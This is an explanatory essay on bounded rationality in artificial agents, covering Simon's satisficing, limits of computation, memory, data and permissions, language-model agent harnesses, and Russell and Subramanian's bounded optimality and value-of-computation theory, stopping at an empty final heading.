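# Limited Computation, Data and Upkeep in Artificial Agents, and Whether They Limit the Agents' Decisions

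## What it means for an agent's reasoning to be limited

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People, companies, chess programs and AI coding assistants are all agents, and all have to make decisions with finite time, memory, information and computing power. The study of how agents decide under such limits, and how they should, is called bounded rationality. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The subject has practical importance for artificial agents because computing costs money and somebody has to keep the machine running. There is also disagreement about whether machines escape the limits of human reasoning or merely have different ones.

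### The ideal agent

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define an agent by what it does. An "agent function" assigns an action to each possible history of percepts, which is everything the agent's sensors have delivered so far. A program inside the agent produces this behaviour. While the program is still working, the function's output is "do nothing", so an agent that deliberates for a minute counts as doing nothing for that minute.

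The usual standard for good behaviour is expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If value is measured in euros, a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A second bet with the same outcomes that loses two times in three has an expected value of ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. An agent that cares only about money, and values every euro equally, chooses the first bet. Where money is a poor measure of what the agent wants, the calculation replaces euros with each outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values that outcome.

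Support for the rule comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 proof that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences between gambles meet three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, it prefers no outcome infinitely to another. Third, if it prefers one gamble to a second, mixing another gamble into both in the same proportion does not reverse the preference.

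Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given one's information, with no effort or delay in working it out. Russell and Subramanian stress that it does not require knowing the future, because the probabilities are the agent's own. Someone who takes the first bet and loses €10 has still decided correctly. The definition ignores the effort of deciding, which is small when there are only two bets and two outcomes.

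### Simon's objection, and satisficing

Simon came to the subject while studying public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran it jointly, and they constantly disagreed over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the officials could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar bought in either place.

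Simon had set out the general objection in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The classical theory requires an agent to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each action will lead to, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do or can perform these computations when facing choices of any complexity. He acknowledged that his own evidence was thin, and described his alternative as resting on "casual empiricism". By the time of his Nobel lecture, he could cite field studies of how companies reached their decisions.

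The alternative is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, turns down lower offers and takes the first one that reaches that price. Simon, borrowing from psychology, called this threshold the aspiration level. It rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't, so a seller who has aimed too high will normally still sell in the end.

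A rule that counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as "satisfactory" ignores the fact that $25,000 is better. Simon answered this objection by arguing that the seller often doesn't have both offers at once, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or reject each before the next appears.

A deeper complaint is that the seller could work out the best acceptance price, which would turn satisficing back into maximising. Simon derived this price himself. On any given day, it equals the sale price the seller can expect by refusing today and choosing well afterwards. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, that waiting costs nothing, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The seller can expect $15,000 on average on the last day, so should refuse anything less the day before. With two days left, this policy brings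 $16,000 on average, because refusing a low offer leads to an average of $15,000 and the other two offers bring $15,000 and $18,000. The best acceptance price one day earlier is therefore $16,000, and the prices for earlier days can be worked out the same way.

The calculation is easy once the seller has the probabilities, but these are hard to get because they include the distribution of offers for every remaining day. The economist George Stigler later built a maximising theory of search, in which the buyer of a used car keeps searching until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon replied that the agent would then have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complicated for it. I think the main question is whether the agent can know those quantities. If it can, it can use Simon's own derivation to decide what to do. Otherwise,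 it needs something like an aspiration level.

Chess shows how much work a good-enough rule can save. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning position and checking only the replies that might spoil it. This was a rough trial on two positions, but the saving would be large even if his estimates were far off.

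An agent can satisfice by finding the best decision for a simplified problem or a satisfactory decision for a more realistic one. Simon and three colleagues did the first when they needed a rule for smoothing a factory's production as demand fluctuated. The full problem required too much computation, so they assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve, which made the best rule a simple linear formula. That formula is optimal for the simplified factory and, with luck, satisfactory for the real one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

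### Four kinds of limit

Simon remarked that part of an agent's environment may lie inside the agent itself, because it has to work around its computing capacity just as it works around the facts outside. For artificial agents, it helps to separate four such limits, because a fix for one may not help with another.

**Computation and time.** A driver coming up to a fork has a few seconds to pick a lane, and the better route that occurs to her half a mile later is no use. A robot is in the same position if its planner needs ten minutes to find what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago, to adapt an example from *Computational Limits*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Some computations are hopeless even without a deadline. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells a calculation by the philosopher Christopher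 Cherniak about a person who wants to check 140 logically independent beliefs for contradictions. By brute force that means about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, and 20 billion years on a very fast supercomputer. (The encyclopedia calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs; the larger number is 2¹⁴⁰.)

**Memory.** George Miller argued in 1956 that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests perhaps four, so people use written aids such as shopping lists. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, as Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, but the shortest solutions follow so little pattern that they are stored in a very large lookup table. A computer without room for the table needs another method. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using routines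 that fit in a short booklet.

**Data.** An agent may lack data that it can't get by thinking longer. A visitor to an unfamiliar town, for example, can't work out which restaurant is good just by thinking about it. Software that has to adapt to a new user has the same problem. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. That text helps with a new user only to the extent that the user resembles the people who wrote it.

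An operating limit comes from what keeps an agent running, such as hardware, power, money, quotas or the operator's permission. It may determine the outcome without affecting the quality of the agent's reasoning. For example, a programming agent may have the right repair ready but lack permission to install it, or credit for the next call to a paid service. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) separates capability from authority, since an agent that can delete a database does not necessarily have the database owner's permission to do so.

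The limits do trade against one another. The cube table buys speed with storage, and money buys more of nearly everything except permission.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that computes which token is likely to come next in a sequence. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The software adds the new token to the sequence and runs the model again, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Engineers call the computation used to produce an answer inference-time computation, to distinguish it from the computation used for training. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, use much more of it, so limiting the number of tokens they can generate effectively limits how long they can reason.

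The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Foster calls it a stateless inference engine, and the software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a loop. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a failing program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests. The harness runs them, adds the results to the text and sends all of it back to the model, which might next output an edit to a file. The loop continues until the model produces an answer for the user instead of another command.

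The text grows with every step, but it cannot exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that both input and output tokens count toward this limit. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for a single request may reach it.

Long before that, the computation adds up. Suppose every tool result adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends everything each time. After a hundred results, the model is reading 100,000 tokens per call and has read about five million in total. Harnesses are therefore designed to reuse, where possible, the computation already done on the unchanged opening part of the text, which engineers call caching.

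Memory problems can also arise before the context window is full. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that models gradually lose precision as the text gets longer. Its developer guide describes several remedies, including compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary to free space.

In an agent built on a language model, the token budget limits computation and the context window limits working memory. The agent's data come from its training text and from what its tools return. Spending caps and permissions are usually set outside the model, in the harness or in the services the agent calls.

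### Cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. It is systematic because the errors repeatedly go in the same direction, unlike ordinary mistakes, which vary in direction.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. For example, two groups of people might guess the length of the same river, after one group is asked whether it is longer than 500 kilometres and the other whether it is longer than 5,000. If the second group's guesses are higher on average, the number in the question has acted as an anchor. Researchers now run such tests on language models too.

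Whether the shift is an error depends on where the number came from. If everyone saw it drawn from a lottery drum, it carries no information about rivers and should change nothing. If a geographer chose it, shifting towards it may be sensible. The definition therefore has to state its standard.

The same difficulty arises with another supposed bias. Psychologists have long reported that some people prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A, which violates the ranking condition above. According to reassessments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of these experiments compared choices made at different times. The condition applies to preferences held at a single moment, so someone who changes her mind between choices has not violated it.

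### Limited compared with what?

Whether an agent's decision counts as good depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a delivery company's program has one second to plan the day's rounds for fifty vans, and its plan is 6% longer than the shortest possible. The program falls short of an ideal agent, which would have found the shortest plan. But perhaps no program could have done better in one second on that computer, in which case nothing is wrong with its design. And if the company's most experienced dispatcher, given all morning, produces a plan 15% longer than the shortest, the program has done much better than the human.

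The strictest standard compares an agent with an ideal one, and philosophers disagree about its use. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders liken the ideal to physics without friction: nobody meets it, but better reasoners come closer to it. Critics answer that physicists later account for friction, while philosophers often stop at the ideal. Another objection is that "ought" implies "can". If no physical agent could check all its beliefs for contradictions, it is odd to fault one for leaving some unchecked. Who counts as irrational also depends on the standard. The economist Gary Becker called any deviation from maximising utility irrational, and Simon observed that his own bounded rationality was therefore irrationality by Becker's definition.

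Comparing an agent with the best that the same machine could have done takes the machine's limits as given. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program the machine could run. Simon had already separated the question of how an agent should act within its limits from the question of how to raise them, so that it could do better as judged from "the mountain-top of a more complete model". An engineer can make up a shortfall against the best available program by writing a better program, but any shortfall that remains even with the best program calls for a faster machine, more memory or more time. However, engineers seldom know what the best program would have achieved.

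When people ask whether machines escape the limits of reasoning, they are usually comparing them with humans. Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three constraints: a short life in which to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy what one brain has learned directly into another. Machines need not share any of these constraints, so he expects them to think differently. They can still have severe limits of their own. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, learned from many human lifetimes of simulated play but still could not search the game through to its end.

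## Theory: the best program for a given machine

Nobody can build a perfectly rational agent for a complicated world, because the world changes while the agent works out the best action. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed that engineers instead aim for the best program their machine can run, which is achievable in principle. They arrived at this goal by rejecting three others.

### Four targets for a designer

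A perfectly rational chess player would instantly make the best move in every position. A computer could in principle find that move by searching every line of play to the end of the game. Under tournament rules, however, a player who runs out of time loses. Because this program doesn't limit its search to the time available, it would run out of time on an early move and lose every game, even though its calculation is right.

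Such a program has what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, meaning it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. They suggested that a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Much AI research of the period still started from programs that were correct in principle and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such programs were poor starting points but said they couldn't prove it.

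An obvious fix is to account for the time that thinking takes. The statistician I. J. Good suggested this in 1971, and Russell and Subramanian call their version metalevel rationality. For each decision, the agent carries out the computations that lead to the best result, given the time they take. In chess with a time limit for each move, it would examine exactly those positions that lead to the best move it could have found within the limit. But selecting those positions also takes time.

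The selection can be harder than it looks. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must plan its delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It can save money by devoting computing time to any city's routes. With five hours, the best plan in their example gives three hours to one city and two to another, and saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, the best plan gives all six to the third city and saves 4. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour one.

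Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. This holds even if the company knows exactly how much each hour will save. The problem becomes easy if every extra hour on a city saves less than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they have a set-up phase in which nothing improves.

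For one common class of planning problems, *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) concludes that deciding how to plan can take appreciably longer than planning. An agent must then divide its time between the two, but deciding how to divide it also takes time, and so on without end.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging the program as a whole. A bounded-optimal program may make a bad move in some positions, or waste time on others, as long as no other program for the same machine would do better on average. Any time it spends deciding what to think about counts as part of its running time. Russell and Subramanian note that the best program and the best deliberation are the same for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation. They differ when one program has to make many decisions. Neyman's 1985 theorem on repeated games similarly has players choose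 programs instead of actions, but it limits the programs' memory rather than their speed.

### Feasible behaviour

The formal definition starts with a machine, M, that runs a program one time step at a time. At each step, M takes the latest percept and whatever the program has stored, and produces an action and an updated store. M can execute only a finite number of instructions per step, so a decision may take many steps. By the time the program acts, it may be responding to a percept it received long before.

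Every program that runs on a machine M produces an agent function. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for M if some program running on M produces it. Many agent functions are not feasible for M.

Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible only if a program gives that output at the right moment. Suppose the task is to play the best move one second after seeing the position. The best move is computable, since a full search would eventually find it, but no program on an ordinary computer could find it in time. A faster machine may make more functions feasible, but it doesn't change which functions are computable.

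The designer also needs a way to score programs. Russell and Subramanian assign a utility to the whole history of the world that results from the agent's actions. Since the designer may not know which environment the agent will face, they average this utility over a set of possible environments, **E**, weighted by probability. The result is V(l, M, **E**), the value of program l on machine M in those environments. The program itself need not contain any representation of the utility function. The bounded-optimal program is

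l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run,

where "argmax" means the l that makes the value largest. Perfect rationality has almost the same formula. The only difference is that the maximum runs over every possible agent function, including all those that no program on M could produce.

### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian restricted the problem so that they could prove particular programs bounded-optimal. Their agent faces a series of separate decisions, and its program runs a list of ready-made procedures in order. Each procedure has a known running time and a known quality, which is the average reward from following its recommendation. When time runs out or the list is finished, the agent follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

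Their example has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. Their formulas give the following values, with zero for an agent that has no recommendation at the deadline.

| Program | Deadline at 3 s | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
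| 2-second procedure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the agent knows the deadline, its best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Running anything else first only wastes time.

If each second of running time carries a fixed penalty, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running, the best program also uses a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. At a penalty of 0.05 a second, the 7-second procedure is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. Quality in this example is 0.1 for each second of running time, so the slowest procedure is best whenever the penalty is less than 0.1 a second. Above that rate, none is worth running.

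Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and a signal tells the agent when it arrives. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An agent that runs all three procedures in turn, shortest first, has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds, but would need 14 seconds to finish the third. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the expected quality of its answer is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

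The 5-second procedure alone also scores 0.25, so this example doesn't show that a sequence can beat the best single procedure. Running the 2-second procedure first provides an early answer but delays the better one by 2 seconds, and the gain and the loss cancel. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it before the 5-second one would score 0.30, more than any of the three procedures alone.

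To find the best list of procedures, the designer need only consider lists in increasing order of quality, because an agent gains nothing by running a worse procedure after a better one. With 40 procedures, that still leaves 2⁴⁰ lists, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's method builds up the best list from shorter ones. If the procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, it needs on the order of a million steps.

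The proofs don't cover the harder problem of deadlines that arrive without a signal. A researcher faces this problem when deciding whether to publish now or improve the paper and risk being scooped.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and drops each letter into a bin. The machine must read each letter before the next one arrives. A letter scores 1 in the correct bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time and scores no worse than misreading the letter.

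The machine could use any of 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that accuracy rises with running time, with diminishing returns. By their formula, a 1-second network reads 59% of postcodes correctly, a 3-second network 93%, and a 6-second network more than 99%. The units of time are arbitrary, and nobody measured these accuracies on real letters.

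The gaps between letters varied at random. Both the best sequence of networks and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence scored about 7% higher per second. When the next letter arrives much sooner than average, a machine that relies on one slow network must reject the letter it was reading, while a machine using the sequence already has a usable answer from a quick network.

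The simulation also included two simpler policies. Choosing the network that would finish in time for 90% of letters worked badly when letters came quickly, but about as well as the best single network when they came slowly. Choosing the network that would finish in time for half the letters worked badly when they came slowly. In another test, the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds while the spread around it grew. The best sequence's performance barely changed, but its lead over the best single network increased.

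The 7% gain required no extra hardware, but it depended on knowing how long each network took, how accurate each network was and how the arrival times varied.

### Close to optimal, given a faster machine

A program could fail to be strictly optimal just because another program uses one fewer instruction. Computer scientists avoid the same problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time needed to sort n items grows like n² or n log n, and much less whether one version runs twice as fast as another.

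Russell and Subramanian relaxed their own standard in the same way. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The constant k must be the same for every rival program and for every environment beyond some level of complexity. The main version of the definition compares the programs' worst results at each level of complexity. The definition speeds up the machine because extra time would not help a program meet a fixed deadline. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster could qualify, and Russell and Subramanian accepted that qualifying with an enormous k would be worthless.

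The relaxed standard permits a program that works for many kinds of time pressure at once. The designer builds this universal program by taking the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and running them in that order. Of the three procedures above, none fits into 1 second, the 2-second procedure is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure is best for 8. The universal program therefore does nothing at first, then runs the 2-second procedure twice, and then runs the 7-second one.

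On a machine four times faster, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. One of the best programs for the random deadline on the original machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. It takes 2 seconds to reach a quality of 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5, so the universal program is ahead throughout. On the original machine, though, the universal program would finish the 7-second procedure only after 11 seconds and would score 0.16 against the random deadline, well below the 0.25 that a program designed for that deadline achieves.

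The factor of four comes from repeated and unfinished work. If runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, they finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. Just before 15 seconds, the longest completed run is the 4-second one, so the agent has used nearly 15 seconds to get an answer it could have had in 4. This ratio approaches four as the runs get longer. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) calls the worst value of this ratio the acceleration ratio.

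According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), Russell and Zilberstein devised the doubling schedule, and Zilberstein and colleagues proved that no other schedule has a better ratio on a single processor. Doubling gives a ratio of 4, while making each run three times or one and a half times as long as the previous one gives 4.5. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach 4. The optimality proof applies to schedules that start every run from scratch, so a program that reuses partial results might achieve a better ratio.

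If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the constant factor rises to four times the largest of their constants. The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. With a deadline, a signal can stop it, but there is no such signal when the value of a result falls steadily with time. For that case, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, like that of Simon's house seller. They set it at the quality that the best program would reach under the same time pressure, which the designer has to know in advance.

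### Finding the program, and choosing the problem

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must have the highest score. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, which could hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these don't play legal chess. One or more would get the best results under tournament conditions, but the definition gives no way to find them. Proving that a program is the best would mean ruling out every other eight-megabyte program, whereas playing a decent game takes only a series of decent moves.

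The proofs for the mail sorter work because the designer chooses from a short list of procedures instead of all possible programs. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger classes of programs. The hardness results for metareasoning don't settle whether this is true, because they concern choosing which computations to do, not which program to install.

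The designer can run the search once, beforehand, on a much larger machine, which is an important point in the theory's favour. V leaves out the computation this search takes. That is reasonable for a sorter that will process millions of letters, but less so if conditions change so often that the designer has to keep repeating the search.

Learning from examples can take over part of the designer's work. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls at most 0.03 short of the best. Their proof assumes that the running times and the pattern of deadlines are known and that future cases resemble past ones. They thought that if the agent itself learns while it works, there might be no stable best program, and that a small agent would have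 to keep rewriting itself as circumstances changed.

Bounded optimality also depends heavily on the choice of machine and environment. A designer who expects a deadline of 8 seconds should install the 7-second procedure. If the deadline turns out to be 6.5 seconds, that program scores nothing, and even the 2-second procedure would have been better. The proof of optimality was correct only for the 8-second deadline it assumed. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* draws the related conclusion that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer.

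This dependence makes it easy to excuse a bad program. On a machine that can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal, however badly it performs. A claim of bounded optimality therefore means little without independent grounds for the choice of machine and environment. The engineer of a mail sorter can measure the chip's speed and the flow of letters. Someone who observes an agent's mistakes and then looks for limits that would make them optimal can choose the machine and environment much more freely.

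Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, similarly observed that, with enough assumptions, one can present people's supposed mistakes as the output of a program well designed for human hardware. He still defended bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence, and named it as one of the two contributions he was most proud of, along with a method for choosing which computations are worth doing. He also made a stronger case for it than he had in 1995, arguing that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for an agent with limited computation, because it amounts to asking what to do when one can't calculate what to do. In his view, one can ask only how to build the agent so that it does best on average.

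Jon Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, an article for *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, thought the prospects for one "right" theory were poor, partly because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal. He listed bounded optimality as one of several. Russell argued for bounded optimality on the grounds that researchers could make progress by starting with very restricted machines and environments. The mail sorter is an example of such progress, though it is a much simpler problem than chess on an eight-megabyte machine.

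## Theory: putting a price on thinking

The designer of a bounded-optimal program may decide in advance how long it should compute, so the program need not work this out as it runs. Other agents have to decide as they go. For example, a chess player with ten minutes left must choose between examining another line and saving the time for later moves.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I. J. Good observed in 1952 that rational rules take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in economising on both. He later distinguished type I rationality, the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, from type II rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberating. Suppose a traveller can buy a €50 ticket now or spend an hour finding one that is €5 cheaper. Under type I rationality, she looks for the cheaper ticket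 because the hour is not counted. Under type II rationality, she buys the €50 ticket if an hour of her time is worth more than €5 to her.

### When to stop improving an answer

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, imagined a program that monitors an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble and must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The right choice depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The program estimates this probability by random simulation. The estimate gets more precise the longer the simulation runs, but the patient is gasping for breath while it runs.

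Horvitz multiplied the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes, at a rate supplied by an experienced physician. The result rises while the gain from extra precision outweighs the loss from delay, then falls. The program should stop at the peak, even though more computation would still improve its estimate.

Horvitz drew the curves without numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that, if delay did no harm, the simulation's answer would be worth 20, 45, 70, 85 and 90 at the end of each of the first five minutes. A rougher method, which ignores some of the links between symptoms, would produce an answer worth 45, 55, 60, 62 and 63 over the same five minutes. The program can also follow a standing policy immediately, which is worth 30.

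| Value lost per minute | Simulation | Rougher method | Standing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8 (stop after 4 min) | 44.6 (2 min) | 30 |
| 30% | 24.0 (3 min) | 31.5 (1 min) | 30 |
| 50% | 11.3 (2 min) | 22.5 (1 min) | 30 |

As the patient's condition becomes more urgent, the program should switch to the rougher method and eventually stop calculating altogether.

### The value of one more computation

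Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to individual computations. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one that currently looks best. More computation helps only if it might change the default. The value of a computation c is therefore

value of c = expected utility of the action chosen after c − expected utility of the default action now − cost of c.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the example of a chief executive who is about to close some factories but could first run a week-long simulation. The simulation is worth running if the expected improvement in her decision exceeds the loss from acting a week later. The ideal agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a value above zero, then takes its default action.

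Suppose option A is worth 0.6, while option B is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance. B is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent chooses A by default. If the agent first works out what B is worth, half the time it finds 1 and switches to B, and half the time it finds 0 and keeps A. Its expected result is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. The computation raises the expected result by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

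If A were worth 0.9, the same computation would improve the decision by only 0.05, because the agent would switch to B half the time and gain just 0.1 when it did. If B were worth either 0.4 or 0.6, the computation would be worthless, because no result could make B better than A. Uncertainty about B matters only to the extent that resolving it could change the agent's choice.

### Looking one step ahead

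The formula is harder to use when one computation leads to another. The full definition, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), assumes that the agent continues in the best way after c, and it subtracts the cost of all later computations. There may be a great many possible sequences, so Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

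The one-step rule can stop too early. Suppose a driver can take a main road worth 0.6, or a shortcut worth 1 if two bridges are both open and 0 otherwise. Each bridge is independently open with probability ½, and each check subtracts 0.02 from her payoff. If she finds the first bridge open, the shortcut is worth 0.5 on average, still less than the main road. Checking either bridge therefore has no value under the one-step rule, and she takes the main road. But if she plans to check the second bridge whenever the first is open, she finds both open a quarter of the time and gains 0.4 over the main road. This adds 0.1 to her payoff on average and the checks subtract 0.03, so the plan leaves her 0.07 better off.

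Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends more computing, so does the best policy, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, perfect information is worth 0.2, so if each computation costs 0.01, the agent should perform at most 20 on average.

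The best policy may use far more computation in an individual case than it does on average. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. The agent simulates the second action repeatedly, and only the difference between successes and failures matters. If another simulation is worthwhile when the two are tied, it is worthwhile every time they tie again, because the agent knows no more than it did at the start and can't recover the computation it has used. If the counts keep returning to a tie, even an optimal agent can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

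Hay and colleagues also found a mistake in the way some Go programs chose which moves to simulate. The programs used a method designed for slot machines, where each trial wins or loses money, so it makes sense to avoid machines that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the method simulated unpromising moves too rarely. It also had no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move. Rules that Hay and colleagues based on the value of computation did better, both in Go and in one-off choices.

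### Anytime algorithms

Valuing each small computation separately is often impractical. Many systems instead use an anytime algorithm, which can return an answer whenever it is interrupted and tends to return a better one the longer it runs. Horvitz's simulation behaves this way. An anytime algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer for each running time. Engineers can estimate the profile from past runs, and a program can then use it to look up how much another second is likely to improve the answer.

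Schut and Wooldridge describe how Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean used such profiles for a robot courier. One algorithm improves the order of the robot's stops, and another improves the paths between them. Suppose the order must be ready by noon and the paths by one o'clock. Working backwards, the scheduler gives the last hour entirely to the paths, because improving the order after noon would be useless. It then divides the time before noon between the algorithms, repeatedly choosing the one whose profile is rising faster.

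Boddy and Dean proved that this schedule is the best possible if each extra second on a task brings no more improvement than the one before. The newspaper company's problem in the previous section became easy under the same condition. A profile is an average over past problems, so it may be badly wrong when the robot faces an unusual one. An agent that can measure the quality of its current answer as it runs is less vulnerable to this error.

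### Deciding how to decide

Choosing what to compute takes computation too, which leads to the regress that bounded optimality avoids. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) express this regress algebraically in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Let U be the utility of a plan and C the utility lost in finding it. An agent that maximises U − C is maximising a new utility, U′. This is the same kind of problem as maximising U, and solving it loses further utility, C′, which the agent has left out. If the agent maximises U′ − C′ instead, it leaves out another loss, and so on for ever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1967 that any theory that allowed for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, but he couldn't demonstrate it.

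Horvitz dealt with the regress by limiting the effort spent at the higher level, and set the limit by experience. The one-step rule also limits this effort, because it is a fixed calculation that the agent uses without reasoning about whether to use it. If the agent takes a millisecond to decide whether to run a one-second simulation, reasoning about whether to use the rule could save at most that millisecond. The regress remains in principle, but it hardly matters when each level takes much less computation than the one below.

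Another answer is to do the higher-level work in advance. *Learning to select computations* treats reasoning as a game in which the agent's beliefs are the positions and its computations are the moves. Each computation carries a penalty, and the agent receives its reward when it stops and acts. A learning algorithm can find a good policy for this game beforehand, so the agent only has to apply it. As with bounded optimality, the designer supplies the computation for the search.

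Ortega and colleagues' agent ignores the resources its thinking uses. It tries to maximise U until it unexpectedly runs out of resources, then acts on the best plan it has. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had deliberately traded utility against the resources used in thinking. This avoids the regress, but a designer can't use it to work out how much computing to buy for the agent.

### Resource-rational analysis

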